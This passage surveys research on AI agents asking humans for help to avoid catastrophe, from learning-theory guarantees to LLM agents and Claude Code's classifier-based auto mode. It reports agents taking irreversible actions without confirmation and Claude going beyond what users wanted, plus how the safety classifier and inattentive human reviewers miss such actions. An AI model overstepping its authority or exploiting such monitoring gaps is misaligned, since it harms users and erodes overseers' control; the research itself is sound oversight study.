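Mathematical work on asking for help also centers on how far an answer can safely extend. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can query a *mentor*, a person who shows what they would do in the current situation. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle.

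At each step, the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the risks and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero, as the number of steps grows.

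To learn anything about situations where it hasn't asked, the agent needs an assumption they call *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. If the agent in x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the added risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if L is 0.1 and a sheepskin is 0.2 away from a doormat, treating the sheepskin as a doormat adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

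This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks the mentor on an ever smaller share of steps, there are worst cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't infer which action is safe in one section from what it learns in the others.

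Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 times. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and picks the risky action on about 450,000 steps. The average risk on those steps is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known family, and the family can't be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. The family "avoid any floor softer than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can forbid a hard floor and allow a softer one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are reasonably spread out, so that an adversary can't concentrate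 them in a tiny region. If the situations can come in any sequence, the family must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

Under either condition, their algorithm achieves both goals. To limit the number of mistakes, it learns the mentor's rule by keeping a weight for each candidate rule and using occasional random queries to lower the weights of rules that predict the mentor badly. To limit the risk from each mistake, it checks how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor took the same action before it acts on a rule, and asks the mentor if the distance is too large.

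### When actions have lasting effects

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have a task to do and whose actions can permanently change what is possible later. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent can't ask for help, it can't tell them apart without trying one.

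The 2025 paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. It proves that the average gap per step and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor both shrink to zero, even if the agent never sees the same state twice. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but an agent whose mentor dirties rugs may learn to dirty them too.

The number of queries is the main practical problem. If we ignore constant factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks is T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state:

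| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query, over a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the share would take 10²² steps to fall to 10 percent. The agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with queries, so the researchers expect that some initial data would help a lot. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Similar-looking states with different risks

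The guarantees also depend on the distance measure. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would put two very different cases close together, and local generalization might fail. A better representation would put them far apart.

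The limestone and the sealed tiles are a household example. If they are 0.01 apart in the robot's features, and pushing a dirty box is safe on one and almost certainly harmful on the other, L has to be about 100. The guarantee on risk weakens in proportion to L, so the robot would have to run for much longer before the guarantee was useful. If the features don't distinguish the two surfaces at all, their distance is zero and no value of L is large enough. The robot would then treat an unfamiliar surface as a familiar one and push the box across it without asking.

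The agent doesn't need to know L or build the representation, but it must be able to measure perfectly how far the present situation is from earlier ones. The researchers compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's rule is simple and the situations are well spread out.

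### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses worst-case planning instead of distances. The agent keeps a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across these models.

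To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of a query falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. For every possible event, the set contains a "twin" of the true world-model that is identical except that the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, no observation can tell the two apart. If the twin is among the models the agent takes into account,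 causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the twin's probability at the start. If w is 0.1 percent, a β of 99.999 percent gives a guarantee of 99 percent, but a β of 99.9 percent guarantees nothing.

Designers don't have to describe the harmful event or even think of it, a big advantage over listing forbidden effects. But the agent must be able to tell from its own observations and actions, using limited computation, whether the event has happened. That excludes damage that leaves no trace in them, such as a floor stain its sensors can't detect. The theorem also covers only unprecedented events, and dirtying a rug may no longer count as one if the mentor has already dirtied another.

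The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that techniques of this kind rely on uncertainty about the environment that even an ideal predictor must keep. A more intelligent agent would therefore still have reason to be careful. However, the calculation is intractable in general, and the agent's models must include the true world. Plaut and colleagues (2025) also point out that earlier reward guarantees of this kind compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has already reached. An agent that had made an irreparable mistake could still meet that standard.

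### How much human time oversight takes

None of these theorems says how many hours a person would have to spend. Saunders and colleagues estimated this for the Atari blocker with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples. At that rate, collecting them takes about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

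A well-behaved agent can therefore be harder to supervise than a clumsy one, because it provides so few examples of what to block. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, roughly the limit for a person, the labelling would take two weeks. Finding more catastrophes would save far more time than labelling faster. If an agent in a simulator sought them out so that every second observation was one, the labelling would take about three minutes.

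Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the person could return whenever the agent was about to enter a new room. For every new kind of catastrophe, the program that decides when to call the person must either call them or block the action itself. It would need to recognize unfamiliar situations almost perfectly, like the agents in the theorems.

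### Choosing where to ask and in what form

A designer can also make each question more useful. Anand and Saisubramanian let the agent choose both the states to ask about and the form of feedback. The agent groups states with similar features into clusters and asks about a few from each. It compares the answers with its earlier predictions and asks more of the next batch of questions about the clusters where the two differ most. If the three clusters in a room account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the total difference, a batch of 20 questions splits into 12, 6 and 2. Every cluster gets at least one question per batch, so the agent keeps checking clusters where the first answers matched its predictions.

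For the form of feedback, the agent compares scores like this one:

score = chance of an answer / (gap × cost) + √(log t / n)

The gap measures how much the retrained penalty function still differs from the labels, t is the number of rounds so far, and n is how often the agent has received this form of feedback. The second term favours forms it has rarely tried. A person who dislikes watching the robot continuously might be unlikely to give corrections, so the robot would request approvals more often. However, the gap can be small even when the labels are wrong.

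In each of four simulated tasks (outdoor navigation, avoiding vases, pushing a box and the Atari game Freeway), the method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. The alternatives included picking states at random and always using the least demanding form of feedback.

Avoiding side effects raised the average cost of the task in most cases. In navigation, it rose from 36 for an agent that ignored side effects to 49, close to the 51 of an agent that knew all the penalties. In the vase task, it rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for the fully informed agent, so the robot probably took some unnecessary detours.

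Only the Freeway test used recordings of real people, and the method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate. It also groups states by features the agent already has, so a new surface with the same features as a rug would join the rug's cluster, and the agent would not ask about it separately. The method treats unlabelled actions as harmless, so the agent doesn't hold back while it waits for an answer, unlike an agent that locks unknown features.

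### Whether language-model agents ask

A language model can ask a question in ordinary words, but it first has to recognize that it needs to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs an agent to rate its uncertainty about a request from 0 to 1 and to ask for clarification whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the agent would be guessing about at least one choice where the user probably has a preference.

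A fixed threshold doesn't account for the size of the possible harm. In the sheepskin example, asking becomes worthwhile at a 2 percent chance of harm if the loss would be 50 points, but only at 33 percent if it would be 5. A rating of the request may also miss the harm, since following a clear instruction can have a side effect the user didn't foresee.

Models often act even when they have very little information about the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's partway through a task and let the models act or ask. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81 percent of its responses in a simulated household, 37 percent in a science environment and 95 percent in an online shop. The model could still see its earlier actions, so some of these responses may have been reasonable guesses about the task.

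Training can teach a model to ask, but the behavior may not carry over to new settings. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect. For example, finding an event only reads data, while deleting an event or sending an email can't be undone. The rules required models to get confirmation before any irreversible action and to ask when information was missing. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none and solved over 99 percent of the tasks.

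The researchers then added new kinds of task, including two in which two contacts shared a first name. The agent had to ask which one the user meant, and even a correct guess counted as a failure. Every version of the model scored zero on both. When scheduling meetings, one version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks. The training had included asking for missing information and, for some versions, examples of wrong guesses, but it didn't teach any of them to ask about an ambiguous name.

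Confirmation carried over only partly to an online shop with tools the model had never seen:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irreversible actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 74% |
| Trained on the office | 24 | 83% |
| Same, with effects shown and some tools renamed | 19 | 84% |
| Same, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 64 | 74% |
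| Office training, then pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67% |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to confirm based on the names of the office tools, not their effects. As in the blue-vase problem, the agent's behavior depended on a spurious feature. Showing the effects helped a little, raising the share of purchases made properly after a confirmation from 32 to 50 percent. The researchers think the training data would need irreversible tools under many more names. These were small models, and larger ones may generalize better.

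### When people approve without looking

So far, we have assumed that the person answers correctly. Figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that this often isn't true. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

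Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful.

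An inattentive reviewer changes the calculation a great deal. If the person catches a harmful action with probability q and never rejects a harmless one, asking is worth

(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)(H − B) − c

With the sheepskin numbers, if a reviewer catches every harmful action, asking is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 2 and 50 percent. If the reviewer catches 89 percent of harmful actions, the upper limit drops to 14 percent. Asking is never the best choice if the reviewer catches less than 52 percent. With a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, for example, the robot should cross when the chance of harm is below 4 percent and go around otherwise.

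Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3 percent of requests for individual permissions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than about harm. Still, the difference suggests that people might consider one question about a whole route more carefully than fourteen questions about single moves.

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user. This limit matters because each new attempt could be a harmful action that the classifier misses.

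The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. On real data, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. There were only 52 of those actions, so the 17 percent figure is imprecise. Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

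In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily cover overwriting its history. In other cases, the classifier applied the user's approval of an earlier action to a similar one that it didn't cover. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, because the possible harm is greatest there. But a reviewer would have to be much more attentive than the testers were even at the start of their sessions.
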